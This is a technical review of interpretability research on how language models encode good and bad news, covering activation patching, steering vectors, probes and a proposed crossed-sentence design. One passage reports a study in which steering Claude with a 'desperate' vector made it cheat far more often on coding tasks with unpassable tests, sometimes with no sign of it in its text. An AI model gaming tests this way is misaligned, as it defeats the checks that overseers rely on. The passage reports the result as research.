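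These differences in wording could help distinguish between the two explanations of an early peak. If "rejected" peaks early because it is a distinctive word, messages built around such words should peak earlier than messages like the biopsy one. If the models handle bad outcomes early however the text expresses them, wording should make little difference. Venkatesh already has the peak layer for all 100 bad-news messages, so sorting them by wording would require no new model runs. The comparison would be only preliminary, because the groups would also differ in length and topic.

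Venkatesh sorted the messages by domain instead, reasoning that if words like "accepted" and "rejected" caused the pattern, it should disappear in the career and personal messages, where the vocabulary is different. The difference in depth was significant in all three models for academic and personal messages (p < 0.0001). For career messages, it was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in two models (p = 0.032 and 0.0017) but not in Qwen-3B (p = 0.069), although Venkatesh writes in the main text that it holds in every domain and model.

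The argument probably fails because the other domains are likely to have plenty of outcome words too. According to *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, the earlier set included job offers and layoffs, visa approvals and denials, and accepted and rejected papers. A model can react to "denied" and "laid off" as words just as it can to "rejected". The breakdown supports only the weaker conclusion that one domain's vocabulary is unlikely to produce the whole result. The personal messages had the smallest p-values of the three domains in every model, so if few of them contain a stock outcome word, that would count against the word explanation.

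### Steering with the two directions

Venkatesh next tested whether the peak layers contain a direction that can push a reply towards warmth. For each kind of news, the direction came from the model's median peak layer:

v = average of [h(news) − h(baseline)] over 50 pairs

Here h is the vector at the last token. Venkatesh scaled v to length 1, multiplied it by a strength α and added it at the last token of 50 neutral messages, such as the one about borrowing a library book. The table gives the results for the good-news direction.

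| Model | More positive at α = +10 | Average change at α = +10 | More negative at α = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 100% | +4.43 | 70% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 100% | +3.07 | 82% |
| Qwen-3B | 92% | +1.13 | 84% |

So the good-news direction can move the score both up and down. But Venkatesh reports no comparison with random directions of the same length, so the result doesn't show that the effect is specific to this direction. The paper acknowledges that the direction comes from the same prompts as the patching results. The direction also contains whatever separates "accepted into my dream" from "received an email about my".

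The bad-news direction did much worse. Venkatesh gives no percentages for it but describes the response as strongly inverted in Llama and as weaker and flatter in the Qwen models. "Inverted" could mean that adding the direction made replies warmer, which would be a failure, or only that its line slopes the opposite way from the good-news line, which would be the intended effect. For the Qwen models at least, the description is hard to reconcile with the paper's later statement that the early bad-news signal is "predictably steerable" and a natural candidate for monitoring.

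The bad-news direction might be weak because Venkatesh took it from the last token at an early layer. Much of the information about the news may still be at the outcome word at that point, so a direction taken from the last token would contain little of it, even if the outcome word at that layer mattered a great deal. Taking the direction at the outcome phrase would test this.

The good-news results also seem to conflict with another of the paper's conclusions, that good and bad news are separate processes rather than two ends of one axis. Subtracting the good-news direction made 70–84% of neutral messages more negative, which is what we would expect if good and bad news shared a single axis. The models could still process them separately earlier in the network and combine the results into one axis before replying.

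### Negativity bias or distinctive words

Venkatesh describes the difference in depth as "loosely consistent" with negativity bias, the psychological finding that people weigh bad things more heavily than good ones and, on the account Venkatesh cites, process threats faster than rewards. Venkatesh also offers a explanation described as simpler, that negative outcome words are more distinctive, as discussed earlier. Venkatesh leaves distinguishing between the two explanations to future work.

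The comparison with people is loose. A layer is a step in a computation, and an early layer doesn't correspond to an early moment in human perception. The human bias doesn't always appear early, either. In *The neural basis of the negativity bias*, Sharpe, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe it as a larger electrical response in the brain to negative words or images, starting about half a second after people see them, in what they call a late stage of evaluation. Even if models did show this kind of bias, calling it a negativity bias wouldn't explain its cause, which might be distinctive words.

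If the word explanation is right, the early peak should weaken or move deeper when a model reads bad news without a distinctive negative word. An early effect should remain when "rejected" appears in a sentence where the outcome is good. The PhD pair cannot test either prediction, but the crossed design described later can. The difference in depth could also come from text length, the baselines or the choice of peak, in which case neither explanation is needed.

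There is little evidence from other models. In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese steered Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with a direction computed from positive minus negative prompts. Adding the direction made the text more positive mainly at layers 12–16, and from about layer 20 the effect vanished and then reversed. Subtracting it made the text more negative from layer 8 to layer 20. So this model also responded differently to adding and subtracting, but the layers where adding worked fall within the range where subtracting worked, so the two effects do not split into early and late layers. The sweep used only four prompts, and Camporese treats it as a pilot.

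### Emotion words in Gemma 2

In October 2026, Hollowell examined the related question of whether positive and negative emotion words become readable at the same depth. The exploratory analysis used the six Gemma 2 models, including base models, which Venkatesh had left for later work.

Hollowell got the token rankings described earlier by passing each emotion's direction through the model's final normalisation and then its unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into one score per token. A group of words counts as readable here if its median rank is within the top 10,000 of the 256,000 tokens.

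| Model | Positive words readable from | Negative words readable from |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | Layer 0 | Layer 2 |
| 2B tuned | Layer 0 | Layer 4 |
| 9B base and tuned | Layer 0 | Layer 0 |
| 27B base | Layer 22 | Layer 23 |
| 27B tuned | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |

Layer 0 here means the residual stream after the first layer has run. In four of the six models (the 2B and 27B ones), positive words became readable earlier than negative words, the reverse of the order Venkatesh found. In the 9B models, both groups were readable from the start, but the positive words ranked higher.

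The one- or two-layer lead in the 27B models is less certain than the early lead in the smaller models, because Hollowell didn't control for word frequency at that depth. At layer 0 of the 27B models, where neither group was readable, the negative words were slightly ahead after the controls. The negative words' later lead is small, with median ranks of 13–25 against 18–42 at the last layer.

These results are compatible with the patching results because the two methods measure different things. The readout skips the rest of the network and tests whether a direction, averaged over 1,200 stories, already points towards the emotion's name in the form that the output matrix uses. Patching replaces vectors while a model processes one particular message, runs the remaining layers, and measures the change in the reply. Information can affect the reply from layers well before the output matrix could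 decode it, because later layers can convert it. For example, the 27B models' embedding tables already contain information about valence, yet the readout ranks emotion words about as well as chance at layer 0. Conversely, a word could be readable at an early layer and have no effect on the reply.

Hollowell's words also differ, because they name feelings rather than outcomes. Hollowell concludes that only patching can show which direction the asymmetry would take in Gemma 2. Applying both methods to the same good-news and bad-news messages in one of these models would at least put the two kinds of depth on the same scale.

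## How steering can work through vocabulary alone

When a researcher steers a model, the added direction can reach the output matrix directly, as in Hollowell's readout. It can raise the scores of words such as "happy" even if no later layer responds to it.

### From the added vector to the next word

Because the residual stream is a running sum, an added vector stays in it until the end. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) considers a researcher who adds α times a direction v to the vector h(ℓ) at layer ℓ. The final vector is then

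h(final) = h(ℓ) + αv + R(α)

R(α) is everything the later layers add. It depends on α because those layers read the altered vector. The model normalises the result and multiplies it by the output matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. If we ignore the normalisation, steering changes a word's logit by

α(u · v) + u · [R(α) − R(0)]

The first term is the direct effect, which depends only on how closely v points towards the word's output vector. The second is the indirect effect, which comes from changes in what later layers compute. In real models the two effects aren't fully separate, because normalisation shrinks everything else in the sum when the added vector is large.

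Suppose the vector at the last token has three numbers. The output matrix adds the first to the logit for "congratulations" and subtracts it from the logit for "sorry". The second represents what happened to the speaker and has no direct effect on the logits. The third raises the logit for "A" and lowers the logit for "B" by the same amount. A later layer adds the second number to the first and, if the prompt asks whether the news was good (A) or bad (B), also to the third. The table shows the effect of steering along three directions when α is 1.

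| Direction added | Direct effect on "congratulations" minus "sorry" | Indirect effect | Total | Effect on "A" minus "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who scores steering by "congratulations" and "sorry" gets 2 every time, even though the first direction only promotes a word and the third changes what the model computes about the speaker. Venkatesh's steering test has this weakness because it adds the direction at the last token and scores such words immediately afterwards.

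A longer word list doesn't solve the problem, because one direction can shift the scores of many related words at once. *HeadEdit* (2026) uses some directions of this kind to adjust a model's behaviour by correcting its logits through the output matrix alone. A direction that raises the score of "congratulations" may therefore raise the scores of "wonderful" and "thrilled" in the same way.

Reading a steered model's whole reply doesn't show whether steering changed more than its vocabulary, because each new word depends on the words before it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the "desperate" vector and had it continue "He feels", it wrote "desperate and hopeless" and then described a man who had called 58 times, a detail that wasn't in the prompt. The vector promotes "desperate" directly through the output matrix, even though the stories used to derive it were written without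 that word. This direct effect could have produced "desperate", and ordinary text prediction could have produced the rest.

### Measures that separate the routes

The simplest remedy is to have the model choose between options with neutral labels, such as "A" and "B". The score can still be a difference between two logits, as in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which compares answer tokens with and without steering. The researcher should also swap the labels, in case the steering direction favours one of the letters.

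The question matters as much as the labels. A researcher could take a message that leaves the outcome open, such as "I just received an email about my PhD program today", and ask whether the speaker will (A) start the program or (B) apply elsewhere. If steering towards "accepted" makes the model choose "start the program" whether that option is labelled A or B, steering has changed the model's judgment about the situation. A second question unrelated to the outcome, such as whether the news came by email or by post, would show whether steering disrupts answers generally.

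Researchers can score some behaviour without looking at emotional wording. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated. The rate rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it at the same strength. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text. The vector's promotion of words like "urgent" doesn't explain that example well. However, the experiment tests how the model acts under pressure rather than whether it registers good or bad news.

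The last option is to remove the direct vocabulary component. For a single word with output vector u, the cleaned direction is

v(clean) = v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u

This makes the direct effect on that word zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of this kind in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, although they studied the choice of software tools rather than valence. Their models read a request and a list of 15 tools and wrote the name of one tool. For each pair of tools, they derived a steering direction from the difference of means and compared it with an "output direction" built only from the output vectors of the tools' names.

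At the last layer, the output direction switched at least as many tool choices as the steering direction. After the researchers removed the parts of the steering direction that pointed towards any of the 15 names, the remainder switched at most 2 of 210 pairs there. In the middle layers where steering most outperformed the output direction, 92–100% of the switches still occurred after the same removal. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 pairs at any layer tested.

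The tool names also showed signs of the direct route. Four of them, including "get_weather" and "get_news", began with the token "get". Steering at the last layer could only promote "get", which the model was about to write anyway, so it never turned a weather request into a news request. When steering did switch the tool, some models also adjusted the rest of the call to suit the new one. They did much the same when the researchers wrote the new name into the prompt, so a coherent continuation is weak evidence of a deeper effect.

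However, steering in the middle layers doesn't guarantee an indirect effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) chooses layers by how well the output matrix can already decode the concept there. In two small models, steering from "London" to "Paris" worked at the chosen layer but had no effect at the middle layer. Researchers therefore need to run the removal test at the layer they steer.

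Researchers also need to decide which words to remove from a steering direction. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) derived a direction that makes models explain things by analogy. Steering with it at high strengths made the output collapse, which Xu traced to a component that promoted the word "Imagine". Removing this component shortened the direction by only 1–5%, and Xu concludes that the direction is mostly about meaning rather than words.

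The 5% reduction in length is weak evidence that "Imagine" was not responsible for the effect. Removing a part of length p from a direction of length 1 leaves a length of √(1 − p²), so the removed part had a length of about 0.31. Xu also removed only one word, so the direction could still have promoted other markers of analogy, such as "like" and "similar". Better evidence is that the cleaned direction worked about as well as the original at moderate strengths.

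For valence, a researcher would have to remove many words. *LocUS* (2026) offers a systematic way to choose them. It scores each word by

p₁ log(p₁ / p₂)

where p₁ is the word's frequency in texts with a property and p₂ its frequency in texts without it. It does this in both directions, keeps the 70 highest-scoring words from each, and collects their output vectors. The same procedure could supply a list of good-news and bad-news words to remove from a steering direction. Removing about 140 output vectors might also delete part of a genuine representation of outcomes, since such a representation may well point partly towards the words people use for them. An effect that survives the removal is therefore more informative than one that disappears.

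### Steering what Claude prefers

Anthropic's preference experiment of April 2026 used neutral answer options, the letters (A) and (B). Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to defrauding elderly people, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between them in pairs. They compared the logits for the two letters on every pair in both orders, 4,032 comparisons in total. They then used the choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, the same kind of rating used to rank chess players from their wins and losses.

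They then steered half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative 50% of the time, a gain of 212 would raise that to 77%, and a loss of 303 would lower it to 15%.

The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Before steering, they had measured how strongly each vector's activation on an activity correlated with Claude's preference for that activity, finding correlations of 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, these correlations predicted the size and sign of the steering effects well (r = 0.85).

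The design of this experiment rules out the direct route. The researchers added the vector only at the tokens describing the activity, and Claude chose a letter at a later token. The vector was not part of the sum that produced the letter's logit, so any effect had to pass through attention.

The neutral letters also rule out a slightly longer vocabulary route, in which attention copies the added vector to the last token and the output matrix turns it into words like "delighted". Making "delighted" more likely would not favor A over B. To produce these results, the model had to link the vector to one of the two options and use that link when choosing. A general disturbance is also a poor explanation, because vectors of the same strength moved the ratings in opposite directions.

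The 35 vectors behind the correlation of 0.85 provide fewer than 35 independent pieces of evidence. Another model's valence ratings of the emotion words correlated at 0.76 with how well each emotion's vector tracked Claude's preferences. Much of the pattern could therefore come from a single difference between positive and negative vectors.

The experiment also doesn't rule out that steering works through vocabulary on the input side. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity may have much the same effect as writing "delightful" in front of it. When the researchers steered Claude at a strength of 0.3 and asked it to describe the fraud, Claude called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in ratings may therefore have occurred because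 Claude was no longer choosing between the original activities.

Inserting "delightful" or "hateful" into the unsteered descriptions would show whether the words alone change the ratings in the same way as steering. If they do, the vector may represent little more than pleasant or unpleasant words. The same limit applies to every measure above, because the word "accepted" also leads a model to infer that the speaker got in. A vector that only imitates the word could therefore change what the model infers about the situation too.

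### Comparing changes of the same size

Researchers often compare steering or ablating a direction with doing the same to a random direction, to check that the effect isn't just damage to the model. The comparison is fair only if both interventions change the model's vectors by a similar amount. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the size of the change can matter.

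A study published in November 2026 examined two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers derived directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, sadness and fear, from social-media comments. Because each direction contrasts one emotion with the other seven, the eight directions span only seven dimensions. The researchers removed this space from the vectors for each text and measured how often the model still classified the text's sentiment correctly. For comparison, they removed random seven-dimensional spaces.

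Both removals deleted seven dimensions, but the emotion space contained far more of the models' activity. Khan and colleagues measured the size of a change by its energy:

energy = ‖h(changed) − h‖² / ‖h‖²

A vector in the smaller model has 896 numbers, so seven random dimensions should contain about 7/896, or 0.8%, of its energy, but the emotion space contained 4.66%. In the larger model, the emotion space contained 8.10% and the random spaces 0.35%, a 23-fold difference. A comparison that doesn't match the amount of energy removed could make the emotion space look special only because removing it changed the vector more.

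To match the energy of the random removal, the researchers removed only part of the emotion component from each text. Because energy depends on the square of the fraction removed, that part was roughly 41% in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one.

| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, whole emotion space removed | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Tweets, random space removed | 0.78 | 0.46 |
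| Tweets, extra loss from emotion removal at equal energy | 2.39 | 1.10 |
| Movie reviews, extra loss from emotion removal at equal energy | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Removing the emotion component still did more harm than removing random components when both removals took out the same amount of energy, but the gap on tweets shrank from about 9 points to 1–2. This matched test also removed less of the emotion component, so the rest of the original loss wasn't necessarily an artefact.

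Each test used 600 texts, so the extra losses correspond to about 14 and 7 tweets, and to 4 and 3 movie reviews. The study made eight such comparisons, counting a second version of the emotion directions. After correction for the eight comparisons, only the effects on tweets remained significant. A stricter method supported only the smaller model's results on tweets. Khan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets.

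A random space matched for energy is a poor control for vocabulary, because a random direction has almost nothing to do with sentiment. The emotion space contained 41–67% (by squared length) of the direction that separates positive from negative texts. Any space with that much overlap might do similar damage, including one built from a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. A word-list space like this, matched for energy, would be the right control for distinguishing the effect of words from the effect of outcomes.

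The scoring adds to the difficulty, because the model's answer was whichever of "positive" and "negative" had the higher probability. Khan and colleagues intervened only at the tokens of the text, so the intervention could not directly change the probabilities of the two answers. But attention could still copy the valence of a word such as "awful" to the last token, where it would raise the probability of "negative". Replacing the two answers with counterbalanced letters would make this less likely.

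Their steering results give another reason to use many random directions. In both models and on both kinds of text, the original direction from negative to positive emotions moved the score less than the strongest of 50 random directions did. After the researchers removed the main pattern of variation in neutral text from the emotion direction, it moved the score more than all 50 in every case. If they had compared the original direction with only one random direction, they might have concluded that it had a specific effect.

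### The same event with a good or bad ending

Holding the event fixed controls better for topic. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* with 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o wrote a good and a bad version of each event in four tones and for four audiences, producing 3,536 texts. The researchers then subtracted the bad version's vector from the good version's in one model from each of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

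The average difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience. The direction from the training events had a cosine similarity of 0.953–0.975 with the average differences for new events. But removing this shared direction from the difference between two individual texts left 83–91% of that difference's length.

These results are compatible because averaging cancels whatever is particular to one event. Suppose a model's vectors for the good and bad versions of an event differ by (1, 2) for one event and (1, −2) for another. The average difference is (1, 0), which matches the direction the two events share. Removing that direction leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), each about 89% of its original length. A very stable sentiment direction can therefore account for only a small part of the difference between the good and bad versions.

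Some of what remains depends on tone and audience. Du and colleagues estimated the dimensions that carry tone and removed them, which reduced their measures of tone to 46–54% of the original values. Removing random dimensions had almost no effect. Removing dimensions estimated in the same way but with shuffled tone labels left the measures at 97–98%. This control is more demanding than a random direction because it comes from the same texts.

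They then removed the shared sentiment direction from the steering vector and used the vector to steer Llama towards a different tone while it described an event. GPT-4o compared the results with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, the wrong tone and the opposite tone. It judged the steered text closer to the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the outcome stayed good or bad as requested in 150 of 152 texts. The wrong-tone and opposite-tone controls show that the effect is specific to the chosen tone, but not how the vector produces it. Formality is largely a matter of word choice, and the researchers added the vector while the model was writing, so it could have made the text seem formal to a judge just by promoting formal words.

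Matching the events also leaves sentiment words tied to the outcome, as in the PhD pair. In the formal bad version of the reservation event, the restaurant's notice was "inadequately communicated" and caused "unnecessary delays". In the casual bad version, customers got a "confusing message". The good versions have to use different words because they describe a different outcome.

The shared direction's stability doesn't show whether it follows the outcomes or the words used to describe them. If GPT-4o tends to describe bad outcomes with words for confusion and delay, a direction based on those words would also carry over to new events. The versions written for children are slightly more encouraging. They say that the restaurant "didn't tell everyone well" instead of "inadequately communicated", so the direction evidently doesn't depend on a few formal terms. But a word-only baseline could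 still pick up cues such as "didn't" and "wait".

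## A test that separates the word from the outcome

A researcher can separate the word from the outcome by pairing the same verbs with something the speaker wants and something the speaker fears. The design below is a proposal, not a reported experiment.

| | "was accepted" | "was rejected" |
|---|---|---|
| "My application" | Good for the speaker | Bad for the speaker |
| "The complaint against me" | Bad for the speaker | Good for the speaker |

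Each verb and each noun phrase occurs once with good news and once with bad news, so no single word predicts the outcome. The composition rule given earlier determines it.

### Why adding up words fails

Suppose a classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights, and predicts good news if the total exceeds a threshold t. Let a be the total for "my application", k the total for "the complaint against me", p the weight of "accepted" and r the weight of "rejected". The word "was" occurs in all four sentences, so t can absorb its weight. To classify all four correctly, the classifier needs

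a + p > t and k + r > t (good news)

a + r ≤ t and k + p ≤ t (bad news)

Adding the two good-news conditions gives a + k + p + r > 2t, and adding the two bad-news conditions gives a + k + p + r ≤ 2t. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

Replacing "rejected" with "accepted" changes the score by p − r regardless of the noun, but it should raise the score for the application and lower it for the complaint. This version of the argument also applies to a linear probe on averaged embedding vectors, provided the two verbs have the same number of tokens. For a TF-IDF classifier, the researcher should turn off the usual rescaling of each text to a standard length, because rescaling makes the score not quite additive.

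An additive classifier can still get three of the four sentences right, so an accuracy of 70% would not rule one out. AUROC within each set of four is a stricter measure because it compares each good-news sentence with each bad-news one. If "accepted" has the larger weight, the classifier ranks the application pair correctly and the complaint pair wrongly. The two comparisons between sentences with different nouns also cancel, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights.

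### What a successful probe would show

A linear probe is also additive, so if it classifies all four sentences correctly from the last token's vector, the model's layers must already have combined the noun and the verb in some way.

"Complaint rejected" might just be a memorised phrase, one that appeared in positive contexts so often that the model treats it like a single positive word. Holding out verb–noun pairs makes this less likely. The probe's training texts would include "complaint" with other verbs and "rejected" with other nouns, but never the two together. This stops the probe from memorising the pair, but the pair may still have appeared in the language model's pretraining data, so the held-out pairs should also be rare in ordinary text.

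Even with rare pairs, a model could use another shortcut. "Complaint" and "rejected" both sound negative, so the model could treat two negatives as a positive without working out whom the complaint would have hurt. It would then get "My complaint was rejected" wrong. A second family of sentences tests for this shortcut by changing only whose complaint it is.

| | "was accepted today" | "was rejected today" |
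|---|---|---|
| "My complaint against them" | Good | Bad |
| "Their complaint against me" | Bad | Good |

A probe's success at reading the outcome may also mean less than it seems, because models combine many features for no obvious purpose. The outcome here is an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two features match. A January 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, describes experiments meant to refute the claim that models make XORs linearly readable even when they have no evident use for them. The results supported the claim instead. One commenter suggests that these XORs are a by-product of packing many computations into the same neurons, since a neuron that one feature has already activated responds differently to another.

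The probe therefore needs a control task that combines the word with an irrelevant detail. A researcher could add "on Monday" or "on Friday" to the sentences and train a second probe to separate "accepted on Monday" and "rejected on Friday" from "accepted on Friday" and "rejected on Monday". If that probe does as well as the outcome probe, the vectors encode the outcome no more clearly than they encode an arbitrary combination of word and day.

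### Contrast sets and edited texts

Each set of four sentences is a small contrast set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples, usually to change the right answer. They counted a model as consistent on a set only if it got every version right. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original texts to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. People scored about 94% on both versions. An additive classifier's consistency on the crossed sentences is zero.

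Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can only reveal failures, because a model may pass on the versions someone wrote and fail on others. The crossed sentences have the same limitation.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited texts for training as well as testing. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A linear classifier trained on word counts from the original reviews was 80% accurate on originals and 51% accurate on revised reviews. After training on both, it was 84% accurate on originals and 87% on revised reviews. Words such as "romantic" and "horror" no longer predicted the label because the editors had left them unchanged.

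The classifier's recovery also shows why such edits can't settle this question. The editors mostly replaced words like "bad" and "worst" with words like "great" and "best", so a classifier that only counts words could still succeed.

Another task in the study comes closer to the crossed design. Its labels depended on how a sentence related to the text before it, and some editors changed only that earlier text, so the same sentence appeared with different labels. A classifier trained on the edited pairs but shown only the second sentence scored 34.2%, no better than always choosing the most common label (34.6%). *Before the Choice* (2026) uses a similar reversal to probe models' representations of future options. One option leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and a paired version swaps these outcomes, so a probe that always favours the same option fails on one version.

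Edits help less if they all change sentences in the same way. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when editors change only a few of the features that properly determine the label, which is likely if they rely on simple patterns. If every reversed sentence contained "against me", a probe might learn only how that phrase affects a verb. The full set should therefore include varied cases, such as a rival's bid, a ban on the speaker's café and a plan to close the speaker's school.

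### Two coefficients for each layer

A regression can estimate how much a measurement reflects the word and how much it reflects the outcome. For each layer ℓ, the researcher fits

score(ℓ) = b₀ + b(word) c + b(noun) n + b(outcome) o + error

Here c is +1 for "accepted" and −1 for "rejected", n is +1 for the application and −1 for the complaint, and o is +1 for good news and −1 for bad. With equal numbers of all four sentences, the coefficients come directly from the average scores:

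b(word) = [application accepted + complaint accepted − application rejected − complaint rejected] / 4

b(outcome) = [application accepted + complaint rejected − application rejected − complaint accepted] / 4

If the texts include only applications, c and o are always equal, and the data determine only the sum b(word) + b(outcome), as with the difference of means. Adding a few texts in which c and o differ makes it possible to estimate the two coefficients separately, but imprecisely. When the word and the outcome agree in 90% of otherwise balanced texts, the standard errors are 1.67 times as large as in the crossed design. At 99% agreement, they are five times as large.

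The table gives invented average scores for four kinds of measurement.

| What the score reflects | Application accepted | Application rejected | Complaint accepted | Complaint rejected | b(word) | b(noun) | b(outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verb | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The verb plus the noun | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The outcome | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
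| A mixture of verb and outcome | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The verb detector, the outcome reader and the mixture give identical scores for the two application sentences. A threshold at zero would also misclassify both complaint sentences in the mixture, so accuracy alone wouldn't show that the mixture contains outcome information. But the regression can't distinguish scores that blend verb and outcome in every sentence from scores that depend on the outcome in a quarter of the sentences and only on the verb in the rest. To tell these apart, the researcher would need to look at the spread of scores for individual sentences.

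The same arithmetic works on the vectors themselves. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes true and false statements in affirmative and negated form, computes a true-minus-false direction for each form, and uses the sum as a general truth direction and the difference as a polarity direction. For outcomes, with h as the average vector for a sentence type,

g₁ = h(application accepted) − h(application rejected)

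g₂ = h(complaint rejected) − h(complaint accepted)

The sum g₁ + g₂ points along the outcome, and the difference g₁ − g₂ points along the word.

This subtraction also addresses the earlier problem that the vector at "rejected" may carry information about the noun without combining it with the verb. In the crossed design, the words before "accepted" and "rejected" are the same within each row, so any carry-over that simply adds to the verb's vector cancels out. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) had a similar problem because it compared words preceded by different text, and it estimated the carry-over by predicting each word's vector from the one before it. Context explained only a small part of the effect at the deepest layer in all six models, but in one model family it explained up to 44% at a quarter of the depth.

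Research on truth probes suggests how the coefficients might vary across layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4–10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. We would expect this if the probes detected whether the city and country match, regardless of the "not". By the middle layers, they ranked negated statements correctly.

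At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more in later layers. If valence behaves similarly, b(word) should be larger in early layers and b(outcome) in later ones. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would then conclude that the model detects words, while one who probed only layer 20 might conclude that it represents outcomes.

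The coefficients also depend on how the researcher trained the probe. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed two features of prompts: whether they came from a test or an ordinary user, and whether they looked like exam questions or casual text. When a model rewrote user requests as exam questions, a probe trained only on exam-style tests and casual user requests labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations made this error 7.2% of the time. The casual "tests" were opening lines from a separate collection of dialogues, so the second probe may have partly learned to recognise the sources.

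A valence study should likewise train one probe on applications only and another on all four sentence types. The first indicates what an ordinary valence probe detects, and the second indicates whether a probe can detect the outcome at all.

### Adding "failed" and "denied"

Results for one pair of verbs could depend on some quirk of "rejected", so the set needs more verbs.

| Verbs | Positive verb means good news | Positive verb means bad news |
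|---|---|---|
| accepted / rejected | "My complaint against them was …" | "Their complaint against me was …" |
| succeeded / failed | "My case against them …" | "Their case against me …" |
| granted / denied | "My request to stay here was …" | "Their request to evict me was …" |

The word "request" makes clear that "denied" means withheld, not disputed. The two verbs in each row should have similar frequencies in English and the same number of tokens in each model, and the two subjects should also match in length. These requirements rule out many candidates. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) started with 190 pairs of contexts for words like "bank" and required identical tokenisation and positions. Only 66–86 pairs per model passed validation. A researcher who wants 40 usable items should probably write at least 100.

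People should also rate the materials, because the ±1 labels are only the researcher's guess. "Accepted" may sound less positive than "rejected" sounds negative, and readers may find "their complaint was accepted" odd. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026), the same participants judged 50 words in isolation and in two contexts each. Participants here would similarly rate each verb alone and each full sentence from the speaker's point of view, and those ratings could replace c and o in the regression.

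### Where to patch

To test whether the model uses the outcome, the researcher copies vectors from each of the four sentences into a neutral one, such as "Their complaint against me was discussed today". The model then answers whether things went well for the speaker, using the counterbalanced letters described earlier. The researcher should copy separately at the verb, the later tokens and the last token before the answer, for the reasons given in the discussion of patch positions.

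The result of copying the verb's vector depends on how far the model has combined the verb with its context. The vector may identify only the word, which later layers then combine with the sentence that receives it, or it may already contain the outcome from its original sentence. The table shows how copying "rejected" would change the score for good news in each case.

| "Rejected" comes from | Receiving sentence | Model responds only to the word | Later layers combine word and context | Copied vector already contains the outcome |
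|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My complaint against them …" | "My complaint against them was discussed" | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| "My complaint against them …" | "Their complaint against me was discussed" | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| "Their complaint against me …" | "My complaint against them was discussed" | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| "Their complaint against me …" | "Their complaint against me was discussed" | Falls | Rises | Rises |

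The regression for patching therefore needs another term:

effect(ℓ) = b₀ + b(word) c + b(outcome) o + b(later) (c × r) + error

Here c and o describe the sentence that supplies the vector, and r is +1 if the receiving sentence is about the speaker's own complaint and −1 if it is about a complaint against the speaker. The full model also includes r and the source of the complaint as separate terms. In a language model that reads outcomes, b(later) should be large at the verb in early layers and b(outcome) at the last token in late layers. In a word detector, only b(word) should differ from zero.

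A positive b(outcome) at the verb is still slightly ambiguous, because the copied vector might hold "rejected" and "their complaint" as separate pieces that later layers combine. The linear probe can help resolve this, since it can detect the outcome only once the model has combined the pieces.

Active sentences provide a check on the code and materials. In "They rejected my complaint today", the verb comes before the complaint, and in these models the vector at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The vector at "rejected" therefore can't contain the outcome, and b(outcome) must be zero there. A nonzero value would point to a mistake in the code or the materials.

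### Distinctive words or bad news?

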